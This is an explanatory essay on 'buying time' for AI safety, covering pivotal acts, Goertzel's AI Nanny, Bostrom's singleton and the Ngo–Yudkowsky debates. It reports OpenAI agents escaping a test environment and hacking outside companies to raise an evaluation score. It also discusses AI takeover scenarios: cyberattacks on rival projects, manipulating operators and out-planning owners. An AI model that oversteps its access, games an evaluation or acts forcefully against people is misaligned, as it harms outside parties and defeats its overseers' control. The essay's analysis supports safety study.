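# Using AI to buy time: from pivotal acts to tools for coordination

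## What it means to buy time, and what AI could do to buy it

In debates about AI safety, buying time means trying to gain more time for safety work before someone builds or uses a dangerous AI system. Companies are making AI systems more capable every few months, but nobody yet knows how to make a system far more capable than its makers do what they want. People who want to buy time worry that if such a system arrives before anyone solves this problem, its makers may lose control of it, and in the worst case humanity could go extinct. Since the early 2010s, some of them have also proposed that early AI systems help gain time. These systems might stop rival projects, help rivals reach agreements, or strengthen the world's defences while safety research continues.

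Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Compute is processing power, supplied by the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. AI labor is work that AI systems do in place of people, such as research, engineering, negotiation or monitoring. The "dangerous level" of AI is harder to define. In his essay *How to think about slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman used the idea of a critical system, one that would cause an existential catastrophe if its developers deployed it misaligned. He called this a simplification, because how much harm a system can do also depends on the world around it, but a single threshold is enough for counting the months gained.

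Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave. Parts of the cave are coated in toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, which stands for safety research, and a weak flashlight that shows where the slime is, which stands for risk measurement. They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint. With AI, several expeditions are in the cave at once, and the gas spreads beyond the one that released it.

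### Why a careful developer cannot simply stop

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the episode rattled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who paused training of the company's models and said that developers might have to pace AI development. Soon afterwards 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for a slowdown, but asked the US government to support work on the tools that one would require.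 The US government faces the same pressure from abroad. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the Treasury's view as: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

A careful developer has little room to slow down alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that developer A is five years from the dangerous level and developer B is six months behind A. If A takes extra care that slows its work by 10 percent and B does not, A needs 66.7 months instead of 60, while B needs 66. A then reaches the dangerous level about three weeks after B.

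Axios' headline calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Carlsmith doubts that it has to be one. In his example, two countries are deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If the rival does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it falls to 10 percent, and the outcome is a compromise between what the two countries want. If the rival rushes, you should too, because that lowers the risk and gives you a better outcome. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, which you would accept only if you cared a great deal about winning. Otherwise, each side's best move is to copy the other, as in the stag hunt, a game in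 which two hunters can catch a stag together but each settles for a hare if he expects the other to leave.

In this model, believing that the other side will never pause helps make it true. Carlsmith grants that the model can also be too optimistic. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway and would not want an agreement. The result also depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If two countries that slowed down together learned almost nothing with the extra time, the risk would stay near 50 percent and there would be little reason to hold back.

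Stein-Perlman accepts the usual view that a careful leading lab achieves little by stopping alone. He argues that slowing down now would delay dangerous AI only slightly and leave the last and most important part of the race to less careful labs. A commenter under his essay disagreed, arguing that a leading lab that shut itself down for safety reasons would change politics, much as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, changed opinion when they began to warn the public. The commenter added that rivals would not automatically fill the gap, since without OpenAI's heavy investment perhaps nobody would have scaled up language models for years. The claim about rivals was stronger before many companies had learned how to build these models. The claim about politics is untested, because no leading lab has shut itself down. Some planners do take the option seriously. Redwood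 Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* follows an imaginary developer called Magma, and in one of the possible endings Magma willingly lets a rival overtake it.

### Delay of arrival, end time and lead time

People who talk about buying time may mean any of three things, and they need different people to cooperate.

Delaying arrival means that the whole field reaches the dangerous level later than it otherwise would have. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, lists several ways this could happen, including a general fall in funding and a shift of effort away from the riskiest kinds of work. AI 2040, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios'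 *First look* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought a much shorter delay, calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. He said that "even an extra year or two" would be useful (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

To delay the whole field, every developer near the front has to slow down, either by choice or because someone outside forces them to. Within one country, a government can force them by law. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such regulation, at least compared with the international case, where no equivalent authority exists and each major state must either consent or yield to pressure. Compute gives governments some leverage, because the most advanced AI work needs a lot of it and the chips come through a narrow supply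 chain. Even so, AI 2040 depends on the US and China both signing a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, describes the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and "buy time" is the first of its four principles.

End time is extra time spent just below the dangerous level, when strong AI is already available to help. Thomas Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who argued in 2022 that more safety researchers should work on buying time, gave the example of a lab that is about to deploy a very powerful model, learns from an evaluation that it is misaligned, then slows down and warns the other labs. By then there are more alignment researchers than today, they know what kind of system they are dealing with, and they have AI assistants. Only a developer with a comfortable lead at the time, or all the leading developers by agreement, can create end time. They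 also have to recognise when AI is about to become dangerous. Stein-Perlman expected to see this coming about a year ahead, from the near-dangerous capabilities of AI systems.

Lead time is the gap between the front-runner and its nearest rival, which the front-runner can use to go slowly. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". One cautious developer can do it without anybody's permission, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks China probably has to be part of the agreement. He was responding to *We Must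 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Amodei (2026), whom he read as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. The disagreement depends on how many years alignment needs, which nobody has measured.

A policy can add one kind of time while reducing another. In *Slowing AI*, a companion post, Stein-Perlman gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute. The ban delays the arrival of advanced AI, but it also reduces lead time because it holds back the leaders while everyone else catches up. More expensive compute would slow all developers by roughly the same proportion. Keeping research ideas from spreading would mostly slow the followers, which would lengthen the lead.

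### A worked example

The example of developers A and B can show how much the three kinds of time differ. A is again 60 months from the dangerous level, and B is six months behind. Two more invented assumptions are that AI becomes strong enough to help seriously with safety research over the last twelve months of A's normal progress, and that a third developer, C, trails A by two years.

| What happens | First dangerous system | Delay of arrival | A's time with strong AI beforehand |
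|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | month 60 | none | 12 months |
| The whole field works 10% more slowly | month 66.7 | 6.7 months | 13.3 months |
| A spends its lead now | month 66 | 6 months | 12 months |
| A spends its lead at the end | month 66 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Someone halts B, and A carries on | month 60 | none | 12 months |
| Someone halts B, and A waits for C | month 84 | 24 months | 36 months |

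If the field works at nine tenths of its former speed, 60 months of progress takes about 66.7 months (60 ÷ 0.9). The extra 6.7 months are spread evenly over the whole period, so most of them pass while AI is still too weak to help much, and only 1.3 fall in the final stretch. But safety researchers at every developer get the extra time, and A's lead grows slightly, from 6 months to 6.7, because B slows down too.

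If A pauses for six months now, it gains nearly as much delay as the field-wide slowdown would give, but it has only today's tools to work with during the pause. B also catches up, so A has no lead left for later. If A instead runs ahead, stops just short of the dangerous level and waits there until B arrives, all six months are end time. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth five to ten times a year without them. If so, A's six months at the end would be worth 30 to 60 months of present-day research, while the 6.7 months from the field-wide slowdown would be worth 12 to 19. The multiplier is only a guess, and it applies only if A uses its AI systems for safety work instead of building the next model, and can trust what they produce.

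Halting B does not by itself delay the first dangerous system. If A continues at full speed, that system still appears in month 60, but A has no close competitor when it does. The halt does let A wait longer before a competitor catches up, because its lead is now twenty-four months over C instead of six months over B. Any delay depends on A actually waiting, the halt holding, and C not speeding up, so anyone who proposes to stop the competition is also asking the world to trust the developer that remains.

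Real progress would be less steady. Stein-Perlman points out that after a temporary slowdown the field may partly catch up with its old trend, which would delay dangerous AI but shorten the period just before it arrives. And if AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, what would normally be the last twelve months of progress could take far less than a year.

### Time bought by people and time bought by AI labor

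Ordinary human effort could bring about everything in the table. Researchers can persuade colleagues, executives can hold back a model, legislators can restrict compute, and diplomats can negotiate. Larsen and his co-authors argued in 2022 for human work of this kind.

AI labor could also help buy time. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, imagines AI systems that forecast risk well enough for a developer to see why it should wait. Others might negotiate deals that both sides prefer to racing, and design commitments that each side can check. AI systems could also help engineers build monitoring into chips, or carry out inspections that protect a company's secrets. The more aggressive options on his list include cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. These come close to what the field calls a pivotal act, an action (usually with a powerful AI) that decisively improves the odds of survival.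 Unlike an AI negotiator, which leaves the decision with the parties, an AI system that disables a rival's data centre acts without the rival's consent.

AI systems may also do the alignment research themselves, which Carlsmith considers the most important use of AI labor. This gets more research done each month but doesn't add months, like the factor of five or ten in the example, which changed none of the dates in the table. A plan can rely heavily on AI labor for research and still leave it entirely to politicians to gain time.

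Carlsmith expects AI labor to be harder to apply to restraint than to research, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions. If governments could already halt AI development and lack only the will, he is unsure how much AI labor on its own would help. Better inspection technology removes one excuse for refusing a deal, but a government may have others. The AI systems that do this work must also be safe enough to trust with it, which requires solving a smaller version of the alignment problem.

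He hopes for what he calls a sweet spot, in which AI systems are capable enough to help radically but cannot, given the precautions around them, disempower humanity. He allows that it may begin earlier for coordination than for alignment research. Tools for negotiating and monitoring could then start adding months for alignment research before AI systems could help much with the research itself. The hope looks much weaker for the forceful methods, because an AI system that could shut down every rival project by itself would probably be past the sweet spot already. A misaligned system with the same abilities could use them against its makers.

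## Early proposals for an AI that holds back other AIs, 2011 to 2018

The first proposals for using AI to buy time were forceful. In 2011 Ben Goertzel, who ran two small AI companies, suggested that humanity might need an AI to hold back other AIs. He was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and he looked forward to the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human ability would transform the world. But he thought nobody yet knew how to make the Singularity go well, and that AI, nanotechnology or engineered organisms could do terrible damage before anyone learned how.

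### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considered only mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a vast number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its makers would program it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

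Goertzel's AI nanny would also have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to stay open to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel chose the word nanny because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

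He picked 200 years for convenience. If people still had no safe successor when the time ran out, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180, which he thought would be no great hardship in a world without disease. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity permanently.

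Goertzel's argument had five premises: people cannot in practice halt technological progress; progress lets smaller and less capable groups do more and more damage; it also advances faster than anyone's ability to monitor what others are building; a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long halt would be undesirable. He expected China and Russia to see an opportunity if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The US Treasury was still making much the same argument about AI in 2026.

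The case for the Nanny depends almost entirely on its being easier to build. Althaus (2011) shared the essay in *LINK*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would keep goals good for humanity even while it rewrote itself. One commenter, jimrandomh, thought the Nanny was better than Goertzel's earlier ideas and liked a temporary ban on self-improvement as a safeguard during testing. But he thought an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world would pose most of the same dangers as an uncapped one.

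His example was the rule against actions that most people would oppose. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how someone presents it, and the Nanny would do the presenting. It could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people might come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. If it accepted corrections, it could also accept bad ones. He also couldn't see how a system ordered to suppress threatening technology would let anyone build and test the more intelligent AI that was going to replace it.

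According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in a book chapter that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they were right, the Nanny would buy very little time, because anyone able to build it safely would hardly need it. Goertzel replied to objections of this kind that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself is a deep philosophical problem, whereas a Nanny is "merely" an enormous engineering project. Forbidding self-modification avoids that problem, but the goals must still be stated correctly in the first place, and Goertzel admitted that this difficulty had no perfect solution.

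Goertzel had less to offer on the question of power. When someone asked what would stop the builders from adding a secret override for themselves, he answered that rivals who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international project would reduce the risk. Asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after switching the system on, he replied only "Oops." Richard Kennaway, another LessWrong commenter, doubted that the Nanny would ever step down, because temporary powers tend to become permanent. Britain, for example, introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed it every year since.

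Goertzel himself found the idea odious, in the way that government is odious, and asked critics for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

### Bostrom on the first mover

A Nanny would first have to come to power. Goertzel thought the leading governments might cooperate to install it, or one party might do so without asking anybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how one party might get into that position in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the possibility worried him at least as much as it attracted him.

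Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. A project that uses this advantage to suppress its competitors can form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a set of global rules with effective provisions for enforcement.

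Whether one project could get so far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Developers A and B from the earlier example are six months apart. If the transition takes twenty years, B starts it six months after A and stays fairly close. If it takes a week, A finishes long before B begins. In the technological races Bostrom looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. He concluded that one project would probably end up far ahead of the rest if the transition took days, but probably not if it took decades. Either outcome is possible for a transition of intermediate length.

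A superintelligent first mover could break into its rivals' computers, manipulate their staff and governments, or invent weapons they could not defend against. Bostrom also asked whether anyone with such an advantage would use it. The United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, did not use its monopoly to impose a world order. He thought an AI would be less likely to hold back, because governments are restrained partly by fear of a huge gamble and trouble getting their own people to act together, and an AI might have neither problem.

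A singleton appeals to people who want to buy time because it has no competitors, so its lead never runs out and it has no reason to hurry. But a misaligned AI that became a singleton first would have the same advantage, and nobody would be left to stop it.

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued, in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, that a single project is unlikely to outrun the rest of the world combined, because intelligence improves through many separate innovations that firms buy, copy and leak. The crowded race of the 2020s has looked more like Hanson's picture so far. That doesn't settle the question, because Bostrom's argument is about what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

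### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky wanted a name for what a careful developer should do with the position of strength Bostrom described. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment, and he wrote about alignment on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. There, *Pivotal act* (2015) applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

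Yudkowsky called this a guarded definition because he expected people to stretch it and wanted to stop them. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might propose a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots, because he knows he can finish it. He could defend its relevance by saying that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, his paper would be a tiny contribution to something with thousands of other causes. Yudkowsky wanted a term for actions that could plausibly change the outcome by themselves.

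Yudkowsky compared AI research to dealing from a deck of mostly ordinary cards with a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones, and the dealing goes on until an ace comes up or some other card stops it. Chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and however many of them come up, the next card could still be an ace. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not, since that is only about 18 days for a developer five years from the dangerous level. Yudkowsky also did not count a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, although he thought it highly desirable. He gave no exact boundary between 1 and 80 percentage points, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about a particular case.

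His example of an act that does count involves an AI that can design and build molecular machines, but whose makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use it to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar month, each copy would live through about 833 years, and the fifty together would do nearly 42,000 years of work.

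The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. The act also delays nobody, so a rival six months behind would still arrive six months later. By then, though, each copy would have had 5,000 years to think and to check the others' work. Larsen and his co-authors later hoped for the same kind of gain from AI assistants, on a much smaller scale. Half a million ordinary researchers could put in the same number of hours, but if each result depends on the one before, they could not do in a month what fifty people can do in eight centuries. Only the copies' thinking would speed up, so if they needed to run a training job that takes a day, they would wait 27 years by their own clocks.

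The other candidates for a pivotal act on Arbital include raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. In what Yudkowsky called the nice case, the prevention would be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. The best-known example, an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, came later.

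At first Yudkowsky also used "pivotal" for disasters, so an AI that killed everyone would have counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of a pivotal act depended heavily on which kind was meant. In late 2021 the page changed to match how researchers were using the term, for good events only, and the bad ones are now called existential catastrophes.

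A 2022 post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that such a delay could qualify if somebody also had a plan for turning it into lasting safety, so a six-year delay would be enough for a plan that needed six years.

Another commenter wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to imagine heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, each of which keeps a failure from spreading. Armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would plan a plant's safety that way. A defender of the concept answered that a general rule about complex systems doesn't help you recognize an exception to it, and that no gradual process was leading from 2022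 to a good future by itself. The power plant comparison also assumes that the same people are responsible for every layer, whereas one careless AI developer can skip all of them.

### Task AGI

The idea behind task AGI was that a developer who needs only one act does not need an AI that can be trusted with everything. A task AGI is a general AI that does only the bounded jobs its operators give it, rather than one that runs the world according to its own understanding of what is good. Goertzel's Nanny, with two centuries of open-ended duties, is much closer to the second kind.

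On Arbital, Yudkowsky treated the choice of task as the central question about limited AI. Developers need to find a task for which an AI that does little else is "a whole lot safer to build". In the uploading example, the operators never have to explain human values to the AI. They ask for a brain scanner, inspect the result, and can stop there. The developers can also leave out abilities the task does not require. Designing a scanner takes a great deal of physics and biology, but the AI could do it without the detailed knowledge of people that would help it manipulate them.

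If the limits are too tight, the system is useless. Yudkowsky discussed a heavily confined AI that only proves theorems chosen in advance, while a simple program checks each proof and then discards it. This might be very safe, but nobody had thought of a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable.

Yudkowsky also conceded that most interesting jobs require general abilities, which limits how much safety a narrow assignment can provide. An AI that can invent a working brain scanner could presumably invent many other things. Some of the acts on his list are also hard to see as bounded jobs. To prevent every hostile superintelligence, an AI would have to keep watching, perhaps for decades, and somebody would have to tell it how much collateral damage is acceptable. Such an AI would be rather like the AI Nanny. Yudkowsky later argued that no AI weak enough to be safe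 without much alignment work could carry out a pivotal act. A system that does what its operators ask would also be dangerous if they asked for something harmful.

### MIRI's plan of 2017

MIRI adopted this approach as its strategy and was telling donors so by the end of 2017. A year earlier, MIRI (2016) had described some hopeful scenarios that began modestly, with a research community that understood the main problems and AI researchers moving towards a minimal consensus on good practice. In its next annual fundraiser, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to happen first.

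MIRI argued that people who rush to build the best possible future are likely to make catastrophic mistakes, both in deciding what that future is and in bringing it about. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to gain knowledge and better judgment and, among other things, to solve the full alignment problem for AI systems that act on their own. First, someone would have to end the acute risk period, when one of many actors might set off a catastrophe with AGI or some other technology. MIRI's preferred way to do this was with a minimal aligned AGI, a system with roughly the capability needed to end that period and aligned well enough to do so safely.

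This divides alignment into two problems. Researchers solve the smaller one under pressure, for a single system with a limited purpose, and leave the larger one until they have as long as they need. This requires less trust in a machine than Goertzel's proposal, because no AI has to govern the world for 200 years. But somebody would still have to keep new projects from starting throughout the stable period, which could be long. The approach also saves work only if the smaller problem is much smaller, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had doubted in the case of Goertzel's Nanny.

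MIRI thought technologies other than AGI might also end the acute risk period, and said in a footnote that some less likely paths still deserved some of the world's resources. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a reader asked what these were, and guessed that they included brain emulation and intelligence enhancement. The reader also could not tell how a minimal aligned AGI differed from a task AGI. "Minimal" describes how capable a system is and "task" describes how people direct it, so a developer could in principle build a minimal AGI that gave its operators very little control.

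## The argument that one decisive act must stop rival projects, 2021 to 2022

MIRI's 2017 plan depended on somebody building a minimal aligned AGI in time. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought no developer was on course to do so, but he still believed survival required something like it. He explained why in long online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. In September 2021 they mostly discussed what sort of mind can do useful science, but Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in a few messages near the start. He repeated the argument more bluntly in a June 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

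The argument runs in four steps:

1. Between three months and two years after the first developers build AGI, too many others will have it too, and any of them could destroy the world.
2. Nothing that people can do without AGI would prevent this.
3. The first developers therefore have to use their AGI for something that does prevent it.
4. Any AI strong enough for that job is too strong to be safe by default.

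If all four hold, a careful developer cannot avoid the hard part of alignment by building a modest system. It has to make a dangerously capable system safe, and do so quickly.

### How long the first developers would have

The range of three months to two years applies to a fortunate case in which only a few actors have AGI and all of them choose not to make it stronger. Yudkowsky expected that owners of an AGI could increase its intelligence by running it on more chips, and that past some point it would kill everyone unless they had aligned it. This period ends when the code or the know-how has spread to someone willing to make the AGI stronger.

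In 2022 he estimated that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so a dangerous project needs less and less of the world's compute. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

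So Yudkowsky did not deny that people could buy time. In the earlier example, A could still wait for B, but A would need a permanent solution by the time B arrived.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared this with nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first bomb, anyone could build one in the back yard, and that governments would be too incompetent to stop it. Ngo admitted that he would have had no good answer then. People could plan arms control well only once they knew details such as how uranium enrichment works. He thought people might also find ways to control AI as they learned more about it. Limits on compute, for instance, had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning, when people expected algorithms to matter more.

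Yudkowsky replied that countries had also learned specific things about bioweapons and signed treaties to control them, but that the treaties had failed. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, pointed out that the bioweapons treaty had no provisions for verification, while the nuclear and chemical treaties had them and had worked. Ngo conceded that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful.

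Yudkowsky's figures are judgements, not calculations. They depend mostly on how much compute the first dangerous systems need and how fast that amount falls. Inspectors have a short list of places to visit if a dangerous project needs a data centre that costs billions, but the list is no longer short if a few thousand ordinary chips are enough two years later.

### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky thought that if an act without superintelligence could prevent the disaster, people could do it now, and he knew of no such act. His failure to find one is evidence only about what was possible when he searched. Ngo expected that AI would create great wealth and scientific advances before it became lethal, and that people would then take AGI much more seriously. Some policies that were hopeless in 2021 could become possible in such a world. Yudkowsky expected little time for that, because he thought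 AI would stay at roughly human level for less than five years.

His example of a strong enough act, which he did not intend anyone to carry out, was an AGI designing tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world and nothing else. He said this would need far more alignment work than necessary, because the machines would have to operate in a complicated world full of things they must leave alone. He had in mind another act that was easier to align, but he did not say what it was.

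The example of melting the GPUs was meant to show how powerful the AI would have to be. It also showed how far any sufficient act lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without being dismissed as extreme. If someone reacted with horror, Yudkowsky could answer truthfully that he didn't plan to do it. In 2022 he called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He said it had to be one, because otherwise melting the GPUs would be the least demanding act that worked and he would have to recommend it.

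He also used it to test other people's alignment proposals, asking whether each could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thought many clever-sounding ideas failed immediately, either because the system they described was too weak to do this or because their safety methods would not work on a stronger one.

Another of Yudkowsky's tests, the strawberry task, leaves out the politics. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. No laboratory can make such a pair, so the AI would need extraordinary skill in biological engineering, roughly the level Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would take. Making the strawberries would not be a pivotal act, but it threatens nobody, so people can discuss the task without arguing about who should hold power. The remaining difficulty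 is getting a very capable system to do one harmless thing and stop, without killing anyone in the process.

Yudkowsky kept his preferred act secret, so nobody could check whether it would work or whether an AI built to do it would be easier to align. The secrecy matters less for his claim that weaker acts are insufficient, because others can propose weaker acts to test it.

A reader of the 2021 transcript asked why machines that hunt GPUs should be so much harder to make safe than self-driving cars, since engineers could train them to recognise GPUs and steer them remotely. Someone answered that the difficulty lies with the AI that designs the machines. The reader accepted this but suggested that people could test the designs in simulations and isolated laboratories. The reader also suggested that the designer might need to know little beyond physics and chemistry, and that an AI that had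 never learned about people would be poorly placed to overpower them.

### Why a weaker AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky's critics were looking for what he called a "pivotal weak act", in which an AI weak enough to be safe without much alignment work could still stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He said that nobody had found one and there was no reason why one should exist. Rival developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as clever as the people who want to stop them. A developer that cannot beat them with its own ideas has to get better ideas from its AI, and an AI that can out-plan everyone else could also out-plan its owners.

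Ngo suggested an AI that only writes short, high-level plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that he could already write a very safe program that did this by printing an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. A more useful plan would be one that people could not find themselves, and the AI would have to understand many complicated things about the world and work out which actions lead to which results to find it. Yudkowsky thought this ability was dangerous whether the AI carried out the plan itself or gave it to people.

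He also thought that dangerous abilities would come along with the useful ones, just as a system trained to drive only red cars will be able to drive blue cars too. Developers might teach the system to refuse, but it would still have the skill.

He didn't claim that separating the abilities was impossible in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, developers would have to work out the methods under a deadline and get them right the first time a system was strong enough to kill everyone.

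Ngo suggested two weaker acts. AI could help monitor every potential AGI project, well enough for the United States and China to build one together without either worrying that the other was racing in secret. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that scared the most important decision-makers into holding back progress.

Yudkowsky answered that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the kind they might accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also complained that the AI did almost nothing in this plan, so if monitoring could work, people could start it without the AI. He regarded arguments compelling enough to change world leaders' minds as superhuman manipulation, about the worst ability to try to align.

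AI might contribute more to monitoring than he allowed, because a government that refuses foreign inspectors might accept AI inspectors that can keep its secrets, as Carlsmith imagined. A demonstration can also frighten people without manipulating them, as the escape of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But the escape did not stop every rival project, as the act Yudkowsky was asking for would have to.

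### Ngo's case for narrow systems

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. He hoped AI systems would do most of the alignment research before anyone had to face that problem, and he proposed this research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought that was a worse choice than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. If developers could make such a system safe, he said, they should first use it for some other pivotal act that needed less alignment.

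Ngo was hopeful because unusual pressures had shaped human minds. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and compete with one another, which favored seeking power. The genome can pass on very little knowledge, so each person also has to learn almost everything again. Neural networks face neither pressure when they train on mathematics or scientific data. Human brains have also hardly evolved for science, so Ngo thought it should be much easier to build an AI that matched Einstein at physics than one that was equally good at taking over the world.

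Yudkowsky accepted some of this but thought Ngo would overestimate how far the abilities could be separated, because Ngo did not know what they had in common. Evolution favored people who chipped good handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants, which evolution had never selected for.

Ngo then described a more specific safeguard. An AI trained to run experiments that last a few hours or days might become very good at them but lose track of what it was doing if run for a month, because it never learned to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky said he would use limits like this along with other tactics, but he did not trust them alone. The language model Transformer-XL had already handled stretches of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) after training on stretches of roughly 380. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove the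 limit, since customers want AI systems that can finish long jobs.

Ngo also raised the idea of an AI that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

The two came closest to a testable disagreement when Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2, a program by the AI company DeepMind, had recently become very good at predicting protein shapes without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanotechnology needed no different kind of ability, developers might be able to do it safely with AlphaFold's successor. But he thought an inventor of nanotechnology would need to form new concepts, throw out old assumptions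 and decide which questions to ask, in areas where it could not practise a billion times. An AI that could do all this would probably also notice that the world contained humans and the AI itself.

In their later conversation, Ngo argued that it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI could outdo an unintelligent person at science but never a brilliant one, since the two people's brains are so similar. Yudkowsky replied that narrow AI would probably stall below even the unintelligent person. He could imagine that 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute might replace one deep thought an hour, but he didn't expect it. Ngo found the discussion of nanotechnology fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump when general intelligence arrived, but also led him to expect AGI later, with more time to do useful things with narrow systems first.

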